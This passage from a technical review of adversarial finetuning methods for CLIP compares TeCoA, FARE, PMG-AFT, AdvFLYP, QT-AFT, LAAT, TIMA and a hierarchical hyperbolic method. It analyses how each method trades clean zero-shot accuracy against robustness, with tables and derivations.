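| FGVC Aircraft | 31.8 → 26.7 | 28.4 → 24.6 |
| Oxford Pets | 93.2 → 91.1 | 93.9 → 91.9 |
| PCAM (tissue samples) | 52.0 → 50.0 | 53.0 → 59.9 |
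| Average of all 13 | 73.1 → 67.0 | 71.6 → 66.3 |

The image encoder alone accounts for the collapse in accuracy on EuroSAT. The average loss is also no larger when both encoders are robust (5.3 points) than when only the image encoder is (6.1 points). The baselines differ, probably because the two papers used different prompts and test images, so differences of a point or two mean little. The rise on PCAM also means little, because that test has only two classes and all four scores are close to chance.

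DTD is the only dataset in the table where the text encoder seems to add a clear loss, perhaps five points. Its class names include "dotted", "matted" and "pitted". Any two of these names are two edits apart, so some misspellings are one edit from both. Averaging could draw class embeddings together in such cases, but one dataset is weak evidence.

### Fitting the finetuning dataset

Schlarmann and colleagues attribute TeCoA's drop in accuracy to its fixed list of classes. Its training loss compares each image only with the names of ImageNet's classes, so training can distort how images relate to any other text. Accuracy fell from 77.9% to 50.1% on Stanford Cars, where the classes are specific car models, and from 79.2% to 51.8% on a dataset of flower species. It fell by only 1.2 points on sketches of ImageNet's own classes. Oxford Pets fits this pattern less well, since it lost 13.2 points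 although ImageNet contains many of the same dog breeds.

One way finetuning could lower zero-shot accuracy is that, with few training classes, the loss does not constrain some directions of the image embedding. The 200 class embeddings of TinyImageNet span at most 200 of the 512 dimensions in ViT-B/32. Changing $u_\perp$, the part of an image embedding outside this span, cannot change the ranking of the 200 classes. But a class from another dataset may also have a part $c_\perp$ outside the span. Its score then includes $u_\perp\cdot c_\perp$, which finetuning can change freely.

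These ignored directions probably explain little of the drop in accuracy. PMG-AFT's extra terms use the same 200 classes, so they also ignore these directions, yet the $\alpha$ term recovered most of the lost accuracy.

Even within the span, TeCoA's loss rewards a high probability for the correct class but doesn't reward keeping the other similarities unchanged. Xing and colleagues point out that it also aligns many different images with one short prompt. All photographs of sports cars get the same target, so nothing in the loss preserves the differences between sports car models.

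Xing and colleagues also tested whether a model finetuned on ImageNet does well on new images of the same classes. They trained ViT-B/32 with PMG-AFT on ImageNet and compared it with the original CLIP. Accuracy rose from 59.75% to 61.74% on ImageNet's unaltered images but fell from 29.71% to 12.32% on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that are hard for standard models. ImageNet-A uses 200 of ImageNet's classes, and both tests used the same prompt, so the class embeddings for ImageNet-A were a subset of those for ImageNet. Therefore, only the images can explain why accuracy rose on one dataset and fell on the other.

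Fitting ImageNet can explain the rise, but it explains the fall poorly. Xing and colleagues trained their own model on images from the web, and it scored 13.32% on ImageNet-A, only one point more.

### Following CLIP's pretraining

That model comes from a method called AdvFLYP (Adversarially Finetune Like You Pretrain), which Xing and colleagues published in 2026. They argue that finetuning loses accuracy because it differs from CLIP's pretraining. AdvFLYP uses one million web images with their accompanying texts instead of labelled classes. The attack alters all 256 images in a batch together to make them hard to match with their texts, and training then improves the matching, as in pretraining. The text encoder stays frozen.

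A fuller version adds two penalties. One limits how far the attacked image's embedding moves from the embedding of the clean image and from the original encoder's embedding of the attacked image. The other does the same for the matching probabilities. Xing and colleagues compared the methods on ViT-B/32, training the older ones on ImageNet. The table gives averages over 14 other datasets, with robust accuracy averaged over three attacks at 1/255:

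| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.03% | 2.35% |
| TeCoA | 51.35% | 33.00% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25% | 34.87% |
| FARE | 59.45% | 22.08% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.27% | 35.61% |
| AdvFLYP with both penalties | 55.84% | 38.39% |

AdvFLYP beat TeCoA on both measures, but it still lost 7.8 points of clean accuracy. FARE lost only 2.6 points, although it used ImageNet and no text. But FARE was much less robust here than the other methods, so part of its smaller loss may reflect weaker protection.

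Finetuning on 100,000 unaltered ImageNet images lowered average accuracy from 62.03% to 60.46%, while finetuning on the same number of web images left it almost unchanged at 62.14%. The choice of data therefore affects accuracy even without attacks, but the effect is small compared with the losses in the table.

Xing and colleagues also applied the matching loss to ImageNet with its class labels. Clean accuracy was 51.66%, compared with 51.35% for TeCoA, so changing the loss without changing the data hardly improved it.

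Penalizing the movement of embeddings helped more. Adding only this penalty to AdvFLYP raised clean accuracy from 54.27% to 57.50% and left robust accuracy against AutoAttack unchanged at about 35%. But the same kind of penalty raised TeCoA's clean accuracy by only one point, and it hurt PMG-AFT. When Wang and colleagues replaced PMG-AFT's divergence between probabilities with a distance between embeddings, clean accuracy dropped from 55.71% to 38.32%.

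CLIP's pretraining changed both encoders, so finetuning that imitates it more closely would also train the text encoder. The side experiment in the first section did this, and average clean accuracy fell to 53.81%, from 55.84% with the text encoder frozen. The resulting model was 8.2 points below the original CLIP, and 6.2 of those points were lost even with the text encoder frozen.

The other 2.0 points may not be due to embedding collapse, since Xing and colleagues did not report distances between class embeddings. They also trained the two encoders together, so changes in one affected what the other learned. Pairing each jointly trained encoder with the original version of the other, as in the LEAF experiments, would start to separate the causes.

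### Labels and captions

Another possible cause is that class labels give the image encoder too little information. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) replaced the labels with detailed captions of about 50 words, which another AI model wrote for each ImageNet picture. Its method, QT-AFT, again trains only the image encoder, and combines the FARE loss with a loss for matching attacked images with their captions.

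Attacks on 10,000 ImageNet images support this idea. Unaltered images had an average similarity of 0.285 to their labels and 0.313 to their captions. TeCoA's attack lowered these to 0.120 and 0.203, while QT-AFT's attack lowered them to 0.171 and 0.091. TeCoA's attack thus reduces similarity to the label more than similarity to the caption, so training against it does less to protect the model's encoding of everything else in the picture.

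Waseda and colleagues then trained ViT-B/16 with a limit of 4/255 and tested it on ImageNet and 16 other datasets, using AutoAttack at the same limit:

| Training loss | ImageNet, clean | Other 16, clean | Other 16, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 63.3% | 43.3% | 21.8% |
| FARE | 50.6% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| FARE with class labels | 58.0% | 49.7% | 23.3% |
| FARE with captions (QT-AFT) | 51.9% | 51.6% | 25.8% |

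Replacing labels with captions raised clean accuracy on the other datasets by 1.9 points and robust accuracy by 2.5, so better text seems to help. Keeping the embeddings close to the original ones, as FARE's loss does, made more difference. TeCoA, which also uses class labels, scored 6.4 points lower than the version that combines labels with FARE's loss.

When Waseda and colleagues shuffled the words in the captions, clean accuracy dropped to 49.9%, close to the accuracy with labels. Removing all nouns had the same effect, and keeping only the nouns gave 51.1%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

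With the larger ViT-L/14, captions raised average clean accuracy on 12 datasets from FARE's 54.5% to 57.2%, but robust accuracy was slightly lower (24.7% versus 25.5%). About 40% of the clean gain came from PCAM, the two-class test of tissue samples.

Cui and colleagues trained all these methods on the same data, a collection of captioned web images called CC3M. FARE had higher clean accuracy than TeCoA in 10 of 11 comparisons, and higher than AdvFLYP in 9. Neither ImageNet's labels nor the source of the images can explain TeCoA's disadvantage in this experiment. QT-AFT beat FARE in 7 of the 11 comparisons, which fits the idea that text gives a modest benefit once the loss also protects the original embeddings.

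### The strength of the attack

A stronger training attack also lowers clean accuracy. Schlarmann and colleagues raised the perturbation limit in training from 2/255 to 4/255 without changing the images or the loss. Average clean accuracy on the 13 other datasets fell by another 5.9 points with FARE and 5.8 with TeCoA. A larger search size in LEAF also lowered clean accuracy, but FARE and TeCoA kept the class embeddings fixed.

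Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that raising PMG-AFT's limit from 1/255 to 4/255 hardly changed clean accuracy on a sample of datasets. PMG-AFT's extra terms may have prevented a further drop in accuracy, or the sample may have left out the most sensitive datasets.

In Xing and colleagues' experiments, finetuning on unaltered web images lowered EuroSAT accuracy from 38.3% to 34.6%, while AdvFLYP, which finetunes on attacked versions of such images, lowered it to 23.8%. EuroSAT's satellite images of different land types may differ mainly in fine texture, and an encoder trained to ignore small changes in colour could lose that information. None of these studies tested this explanation.

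### Similar embeddings for attacked images

Image embeddings of different classes can also become similar. The preprint *TIMA* (2024) reports this for images attacked with a limit of 8/255, twice the highest limit in the tests above.

*TIMA* describes similarity between the embeddings of individual photographs after an attack. This can occur with the original text encoder, with the distances between class embeddings unchanged. Clustered class embeddings are a separate problem, which can also affect accuracy on unaltered images.

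The two kinds of closeness also cause errors in different ways. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the embeddings of an attacked dog photograph and an attacked cat photograph, scaled to length 1. For any class embedding $c$ of length 1,

$$|u_1\cdot c-u_2\cdot c|\le\|u_1-u_2\|_2$$

If the two photographs have nearly the same embedding, they get nearly the same score for every class. The model will then usually assign both to the same class, which is wrong for at least one of them. Moving the "dog" and "cat" embeddings further apart could separate the photographs only if $u_1$ and $u_2$ still differed.

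Similar embeddings for attacked images explain low robust accuracy. They would help explain low clean accuracy only if finetuning also drew clean images of different classes together. Xing and colleagues made a related measurement on 256 ImageNet images, the average angle between each clean image's embedding and that of its attacked copy. It was about 34 degrees in the original CLIP, 7 degrees after AdvFLYP and 6 degrees with the added penalties.

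A small angle between an image's clean and adversarial embeddings is good for robustness, but it doesn't show that the model still separates the classes. An encoder that gave every image the same embedding would have an angle of zero. Comparing the average similarity between clean images of different classes before and after finetuning would show whether the image embeddings had clustered too.

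## What pushing class embeddings apart gains and costs

If class embeddings that lie too close together cause errors, pushing them apart might prevent some of those errors. Two methods, LAAT and TIMA, do this while training a model to resist altered images. Both resisted strong attacks better than TeCoA, which leaves CLIP's class embeddings unchanged. But the wider spacing did little to improve clean accuracy. LAAT, which spreads the classes by a fixed formula, scored about 6 points below TeCoA on clean images.

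### Slow learning from crowded targets

*Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea with LAAT (Language-driven, Anchor-based Adversarial Training). LAAT takes only the text encoder from CLIP and uses it to compute the class embeddings, which it scales to length 1 and keeps fixed as targets. A separate image model then learns to place attacked images near their class's target.

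Li and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs, using the original CLIP embeddings as targets and an attack limit of 8/255. Accuracy rose slowly and ended far below that of the same network trained on targets spaced as far apart as possible. But those targets can't replace CLIP's, because they are unrelated to the meaning of the class names and so provide no target for a new class.

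The evenly spaced targets had an average cosine similarity of −0.01. For the same 100 classes, five CLIP text encoders gave averages between 0.70 and 0.78. The averages stayed high even for random Wikipedia sentences, so the shared prompt wasn't the cause.

A short calculation suggests why crowded targets slow the training. If $N$ vectors of length 1 have an average pairwise similarity of $\bar s$, their average similarity to the direction of their mean is

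$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\,\bar s}{N}}$$

Training maximized the similarity between each image's embedding and its target. For the text encoder in this experiment, ViT-B/16, $\bar s$ is 0.761, so a network that gave every image the same embedding, in the direction of the mean target, would reach an average similarity of 0.87 out of a possible 1 without telling any classes apart. Li and colleagues give a different explanation, that crowded targets lie closer to the boundaries between classes, which makes attacks easier.

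### The expansion algorithm

CLIP's class embeddings have length 1, so they lie on the surface of a sphere, where they cluster in one region. LAAT spreads them out in three steps.

First, it computes the centre $v$ of the class embeddings, which is their mean scaled to length 1, and rotates the sphere so that $v$ sits at the pole. Each class $i$ then has a polar angle $\varphi_i$, its angle from the pole. Second, LAAT finds the largest of these angles, $\varphi_{\max}$, and stretches them all in proportion:

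$$\varphi'_i=90^\circ\cdot\frac{\varphi_i}{\varphi_{\max}}$$

The stretch moves the outermost class to the equator but never beyond it, because past the equator, classes from opposite sides could move closer together in the other hemisphere. The other angles, which correspond to longitude on a globe, don't change. Third, LAAT rotates the sphere back.

The rotation only makes the coordinates convenient. Without it, we can write each class embedding as $c_i=\cos\varphi_i\,v+\sin\varphi_i\,w_i$, where $w_i$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $v$. The expanded embedding is then $\cos\varphi'_i\,v+\sin\varphi'_i\,w_i$.

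The table shows the average similarities that Li and colleagues measured on CIFAR-100, with the distance between two classes that have exactly this similarity:

| Text encoder | Similarity before | Similarity after | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50x4 | 0.700 | 0.238 | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| RN50x16 | 0.710 | 0.253 | 0.76 | 1.22 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.779 | 0.199 | 0.66 | 1.27 |
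| ViT-B/16 | 0.761 | 0.195 | 0.69 | 1.27 |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.746 | 0.222 | 0.71 | 1.25 |

For ViT-L/14, the distance grows by 75%, and a typical class's angle from the centre increases from about 30 degrees to about 61. The outermost class determines how far all the others move, so a single outlier can limit the expansion.

LAAT computes its settings, including $\varphi_{\max}$, from the training classes and reuses them for new classes. A new class that lies further out than any training class therefore ends up beyond the equator.

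### What the expansion gained in LAAT

With expanded targets, ResNet-18 ended up almost as robust as with evenly spaced ones. Li and colleagues then tested each part of LAAT on CIFAR-FS, a version of CIFAR-100 in which the test classes don't appear in training. They used a small network that chose among five classes at a time, so random guessing would score 20%.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
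|---|---|---|
| Original class embeddings | 41.91% | 27.91% |
| Expanded class embeddings | 46.98% | 32.71% |
| Expanded, with a classification loss | 54.02% | 37.69% |
| The same, plus a smoothness term | 55.60% | 40.12% |

Expansion alone raised clean accuracy by 5.1 points, so wider distances can help on unaltered images. Changing the loss helped more. In the first two rows, training pulls every image towards its target. The classification loss in the third row only requires the correct class to score higher than the others. With this loss, the average similarity between images and their targets fell from 0.455 to 0.205, but accuracy rose. (The smoothness term keeps the embeddings of an image and its attacked copy close together.)

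Li and colleagues list no run that combines the classification loss with the original class embeddings, so the benefit of pushing the embeddings apart under that loss is unknown.

The benefit may also depend on LAAT's omission of the factor of up to 100 by which CLIP multiplies its similarities. Without this factor, the scores of two classes at distance $d$ can differ by at most $d$, so the predicted probability of one class can be at most $e^d$ times that of the other. This limit is about 2.0 at a distance of 0.71 and 3.5 at 1.25, so wider spacing allows more confident predictions. With a factor of 100, the limit at 0.71 is already too high to matter in practice.

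### TIMA: repulsion with a brake

TIMA (Text-Image Mutual Awareness) appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in revised form at the AAAI conference in 2026. It finetunes both of CLIP's encoders. It trains the text encoder with a two-term loss, whereas LAAT moves the class embeddings by a formula.

The first term comes from *Learning towards Minimum Hyperspherical Energy* (2018), which applied it to the weights of neurons in a network. It treats vectors as electric charges on a sphere that repel one another. Their energy is

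$$E_s=\sum_{i\ne j}\frac{1}{\|\hat w_i-\hat w_j\|_2^{\,s}}$$

where $\hat w_i$ is the $i$-th vector scaled to length 1 and $s$ is a positive number. With $s=1$, this is the Thomson problem in physics, which asks how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves. As the number of vectors grows, the arrangement with the lowest energy approaches an even spread over the whole sphere, according to *Learning with Hyperspherical Uniformity* (2021).

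*TIMA* applies a modified version to the class embeddings $t_j$:

$$L_{\text{energy}}=\sum_{j}\sum_{k\ne j}\frac{1}{1+\|t_j-t_k\|_2^2}$$

If the embeddings have length 1, a pair with similarity 0.95 adds 0.91 to the sum and a pair with similarity 0.75 adds 0.67, so training can lower the sum by moving classes apart.

The added 1 prevents extreme training steps when two classes almost coincide, but it also changes which pairs repel each other most. In the original formula, the repulsion grows without limit as two vectors get closer. In the modified one, it peaks at a distance of 0.58, or a similarity of 0.83, and weakens for closer pairs, which a model is most likely to confuse.

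The second term preserves CLIP's original predictions on clean images, using the same Kullback-Leibler divergence as PMG-AFT:

$$L_{\text{consistency}}=\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(p_i\,\|\,q_i\big)$$

Here $p_i$ denotes the original CLIP's class probabilities for image $i$, and $q_i$ denotes the probabilities from the original image encoder with the new class embeddings. TIMA weights the two terms equally.

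The terms conflict even when spreading the classes would do no harm. Moving all classes away from their mean by the same factor widens every gap between an image's class scores. If the gaps for the husky photograph doubled, the model would still answer "dog", but the probability of that answer would rise from 88% to 98%. The consistency term would penalize this change.

### The adaptive margin

For the image encoder, TIMA changes TeCoA's classification loss by subtracting a number $M_{ik}$ from the score of each class $k$. For an image $i$ of class $y$,

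$$M_{ik}=\begin{cases}0.1\,\cos(t_y,t_k) & \text{if } \cos(\hat z_i,t_k)\ge 0.95\,\cos(\hat z_i,t_y)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\hat z_i$ is the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. The condition selects classes that are easy to confuse with the correct one.

The correct class also meets the condition, and its similarity to itself is 1, so its own score drops by 0.1. It therefore needs an extra lead of $0.1\,(1-\cos(t_y,t_k))$ over each easily confused class. *TIMA* describes the margin as larger for more similar classes, but its formulas give the opposite. The extra lead is 0.025 at a similarity of 0.75, only 0.005 at 0.95, and the full 0.1 over classes that are not easily confused. The required lead is thus smallest for the closest pairs, where the short distance already limits the possible gap.

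### TIMA and LAAT compared with TeCoA

*TIMA* compares the methods on ViT-B/32, finetuned on TinyImageNet for ten epochs with a training limit of 1/255. The table gives average accuracy in percent over 14 datasets, including TinyImageNet. The attack is projected gradient descent.

| Method | Clean | Attacked, 1/255 | Attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 67.76 | 8.37 | 6.57 |
| TeCoA | 53.81 | 28.00 | 8.35 |
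| PMG-AFT | 56.23 | 29.89 | 5.43 |
| LAAT | 47.78 | 26.05 | 11.70 |
| TIMA | 59.31 | 32.69 | 21.65 |

TIMA's clean accuracy is 5.50 points above TeCoA's and 11.53 above LAAT's, but still 8.45 below the original CLIP's.

The last column probably overstates robustness. On Food101, a dataset of dishes, the original CLIP scored 3.95% at a limit of 1/255 and 10.10% at 8/255. The larger limit allows every alteration that the smaller one does, so accuracy under the strongest possible attack could not be higher at 8/255. On STL-10, a dataset with ten classes, TeCoA scored 40.93% at 8/255. Li and colleagues measured only 0.98% for a TeCoA model at the same limit, using more and larger attack steps. That model was trained on ImageNet, but the training data is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

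Li and colleagues' own test is better evidence that LAAT resists strong attacks. They trained ViT-B/32 on ImageNet, using a perturbation limit of 8/255 for both training and attack. Under attack on STL-10, the LAAT model scored 41.12% and a TeCoA model 1.46%. They didn't report clean accuracy for this comparison, so we can't tell from it how much clean accuracy was lost in exchange for the robustness.

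*TIMA* reports that LAAT's clean accuracy was 6.0 points below TeCoA's. Its 2024 preprint reports a similar result for models finetuned on ImageNet, with average accuracy over ten datasets of 51.60% for LAAT and 59.85% for TeCoA. LAAT also uses a different loss from TeCoA, so the wider spacing may not explain the whole gap. But greater distance between classes does not preserve clean accuracy by itself.

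### Why LAAT might lose clean accuracy

*TIMA* attributes LAAT's low clean accuracy to a loss of similarity between related classes. It supports this with colour-coded grids for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, showing the similarities among the class embeddings and between classes and clean images. After LAAT's expansion, pairs such as cats and dogs or cars and trucks are less similar than in the original CLIP. TIMA preserves more of that similarity.

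The expansion algorithm lowers these similarities, but it should largely preserve which classes are closest. Suppose two related classes have a similarity of 0.90 and two unrelated ones 0.75, and all four lie 30 degrees from the centre. If the expansion moves them to 61 degrees, the similarities fall to 0.69 and 0.24, so the gap between the related and unrelated pairs widens. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' claim that close classes stay close. The order can change slightly when classes start at different angles from the centre.

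The more serious problem may be that the class embeddings match the images less well, because the expansion moves them without regard to where the images lie. Suppose two classes lie 27 and 33 degrees from the centre, and an image has a similarity of 0.25 to each class and 0.23 to the centre. If the expansion doubles both angles, the similarities to the classes become 0.216 and 0.189. The class nearer the centre now leads by 0.026, about five times the median margin that Ren and colleagues measured in CLIP. Contraction instead favours classes farther from the centre.

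Finetuning can correct such a bias for the training classes, because the image encoder adapts to the new class embeddings, but the correction may not carry over to classes outside the training set. The results for individual datasets fit this explanation. On TinyImageNet, which both methods used for training, LAAT scored 75.84% and TeCoA 76.00%. LAAT scored much lower than TeCoA on Oxford Pets (51.21% vs. 75.33%), DTD textures (18.14% vs. 29.73%) and flower species (29.68% vs. 40.82%).

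One could test the explanation without training by applying the expansion to the original CLIP's class embeddings and measuring clean accuracy. A large drop would show that moving the classes away from their matching images lowers accuracy even when the classes keep their order of closeness to one another.

How often an encoder places related classes close together does not clearly predict how well LAAT works. Li and colleagues used CIFAR-100's 20 groups of five related classes to measure how often a class's nearest neighbours belong to its own group. ViT-B/16 had the highest share, 61.4%, and the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-FS, 55.60%. But RN50x16 had the lowest share, 54.4%, and the second-best accuracy, 53.86%. With only five encoders, ViT-B/16 could have ranked first on both measures by coincidence.

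### The correlation between similarity and margin

*TIMA* also reports a correlation of −0.685 between class similarity and what it calls the logit margin, measured across images on a TeCoA model under attack at 8/255. Class similarity here means the similarity between an image's correct class and the wrong class with the highest score. According to *TIMA*, the correlation shows that similar classes are more vulnerable to attack and that training should treat them differently.

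The definition of the margin implies the opposite. *TIMA* subtracts the correct class's score from the wrong class's, so a larger margin means a worse error. A negative correlation then means the wrong class leads by less when it is more similar to the correct one. The figure's caption repeats the definition, so a simple mistake in one formula is unlikely.

Part of the correlation may also be geometric. The margin is the distance between the two classes times $\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is now the angle between the image embedding and the direction from the correct class to the wrong one. Most images are misclassified at this limit, so the margins are mostly positive and shrink as the classes become more similar.

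This effect alone could produce the reported correlation. Suppose the similarities are spread evenly from 0.60 to 0.95 and $\cos\theta$ is independent of them. If the standard deviation of $\cos\theta$ is a quarter of its average, the correlation between similarity and margin is about −0.69. The range and standard deviation are invented, so this example does not show how much of the reported correlation is geometric. Dividing each margin by the distance between the two classes would remove the effect, and any remaining correlation would need another explanation.

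Which wrong class an attack reaches could also contribute. An attack that moves an image embedding only a little will usually reach a neighbouring class, while one that moves it far can reach an unrelated class and give it a large lead. Large margins would then occur with low similarity even if similar classes were no easier to attack.

### Which part of TIMA raised clean accuracy

The 2024 preprint of *TIMA* tests the text and image parts separately. The table gives averages over ten datasets for ViT-B/32 finetuned on TinyImageNet. In the preprint, the image part also includes a term that keeps predictions on attacked images close to the original CLIP's predictions on clean images.

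| Method | Clean | Attacked, 1/255 | Attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 54.55 | 30.87 | 7.87 |
| TeCoA + text part | 54.74 | 31.04 | 12.24 |
| TeCoA + image part | 58.97 | 32.49 | 19.45 |
| TIMA (both parts) | 59.32 | 33.17 | 22.64 |
| LAAT | 47.46 | 31.28 | 11.58 |
| LAAT + image part | 55.84 | 32.25 | 21.66 |

Spreading the class embeddings raised clean accuracy by only 0.2 points when added to TeCoA and by 0.4 when added to TIMA's image part. The image part alone raised it by 4.4 points over TeCoA, so TIMA's advantage on clean images comes almost entirely from how it trains the image encoder. Spreading the embeddings raised accuracy under attack at 8/255 by more, 4.4 and 3.2 points respectively, but the attack at that limit was probably weak.

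The ImageNet run supports this reading. TIMA averaged 64.37% on it, 4.5 points above TeCoA, although the text part had only a thousandth of the weight it had in the TinyImageNet run. In the preprint's formulas, only the text part changes the class embeddings, so they probably moved very little in the ImageNet run.

Adding the image part to LAAT raised its clean accuracy by 8.4 points, but it stayed 3.1 points below TeCoA with the same addition. The consistency term may explain why TIMA's text part avoids this loss, or it may simply allow less spreading. The results can't separate these possibilities, because they include no run with the energy term alone and don't list the distances TIMA reached.

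TIMA also raised accuracy without any attacks in training. When finetuned on unaltered TinyImageNet images, it averaged 65.95% clean accuracy, compared with 63.71% for TeCoA's loss. Its robust accuracy at 1/255 was 11.72%, far above the 0.87% for TeCoA's loss but only 3.4 points above the original CLIP's.

### Arranging classes in a hierarchy

A more recent method also changes the class embeddings but doesn't try to spread them evenly. In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that training images to match fixed text embeddings lowers both clean accuracy and robustness. Their method trains the image encoder together with the last layer of the text encoder, which projects texts into the space they share with images.

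The method arranges classes in a tree, so that "wolf" belongs to "canine" and "canine" to "carnivore". Each level has its own prompts. Training matches the average embedding of a group of images, such as all wolves and dogs in a batch, with the prompt for the broader class. The attack has to find one perturbation per image that causes errors at every level at once, and it also slightly shifts the prompt embeddings.

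Dong and colleagues measure distances in hyperbolic space, which they represent as a ball. Broad classes lie near its centre and specific ones near its edge. For two points at the same distance $\eta$ from the centre of a ball with radius 1, and with an angle $\theta$ between them, the hyperbolic distance is

$$d=\operatorname{arccosh}\!\left(1+\frac{4\eta^2(1-\cos\theta)}{(1-\eta^2)^2}\right)$$

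Two classes with a cosine similarity of 0.75 are a hyperbolic distance of 0.91 apart at $\eta=0.5$ and 3.85 apart at $\eta=0.9$. The method can therefore separate specific classes by moving them outwards, without changing the angle between them. If all classes lie equally far from the centre, the nearest class in hyperbolic distance is also the one with the highest cosine similarity. The larger distances can then affect what the model learns, but they don't change how it ranks the classes.

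Dong and colleagues finetuned ViT-B/32 on ImageNet and averaged accuracy over 15 datasets, with AutoAttack at a limit of 1/255:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.90% | 2.69% |
| TeCoA | 52.62% | 37.62% |
| PMG-AFT | 57.36% | 38.09% |
| FARE | 59.67% | 37.18% |
| AoS (an earlier method by the same group) | 61.70% | 42.18% |
| Hierarchical method | 62.14% | 42.72% |

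The hierarchical method lost only 2.8 points of clean accuracy, and a version with five different class trees lost 2.4. Its advantage over other methods shrank with stronger training attacks. At an attack limit of 4/255, it scored 38.75% on clean images, compared with 37.67% for TeCoA.

The hierarchy alone accounts for little of the improvement. Adding the broader classes to TeCoA with ordinary distances raised clean accuracy from 52.62% to 53.24%. The best version with ordinary distances also used the method's other loss terms and separate settings for each level, and it reached 57.67%. The remaining 4.5 points came with hyperbolic distances.

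The method also includes a loss term that keeps attacked images at a small fixed distance from their class embedding instead of pulling them all onto it. Adding this term to the hierarchical loss raised clean accuracy from 59.27% to 62.35%. This fits Xing and colleagues' argument that TeCoA loses detail by giving all images of a class the same target.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training the text encoder's last layer. Repeating Dong and colleagues' training with that layer frozen would measure this effect, and comparing the distances between class embeddings in the two models would show whether the classes had moved apart.
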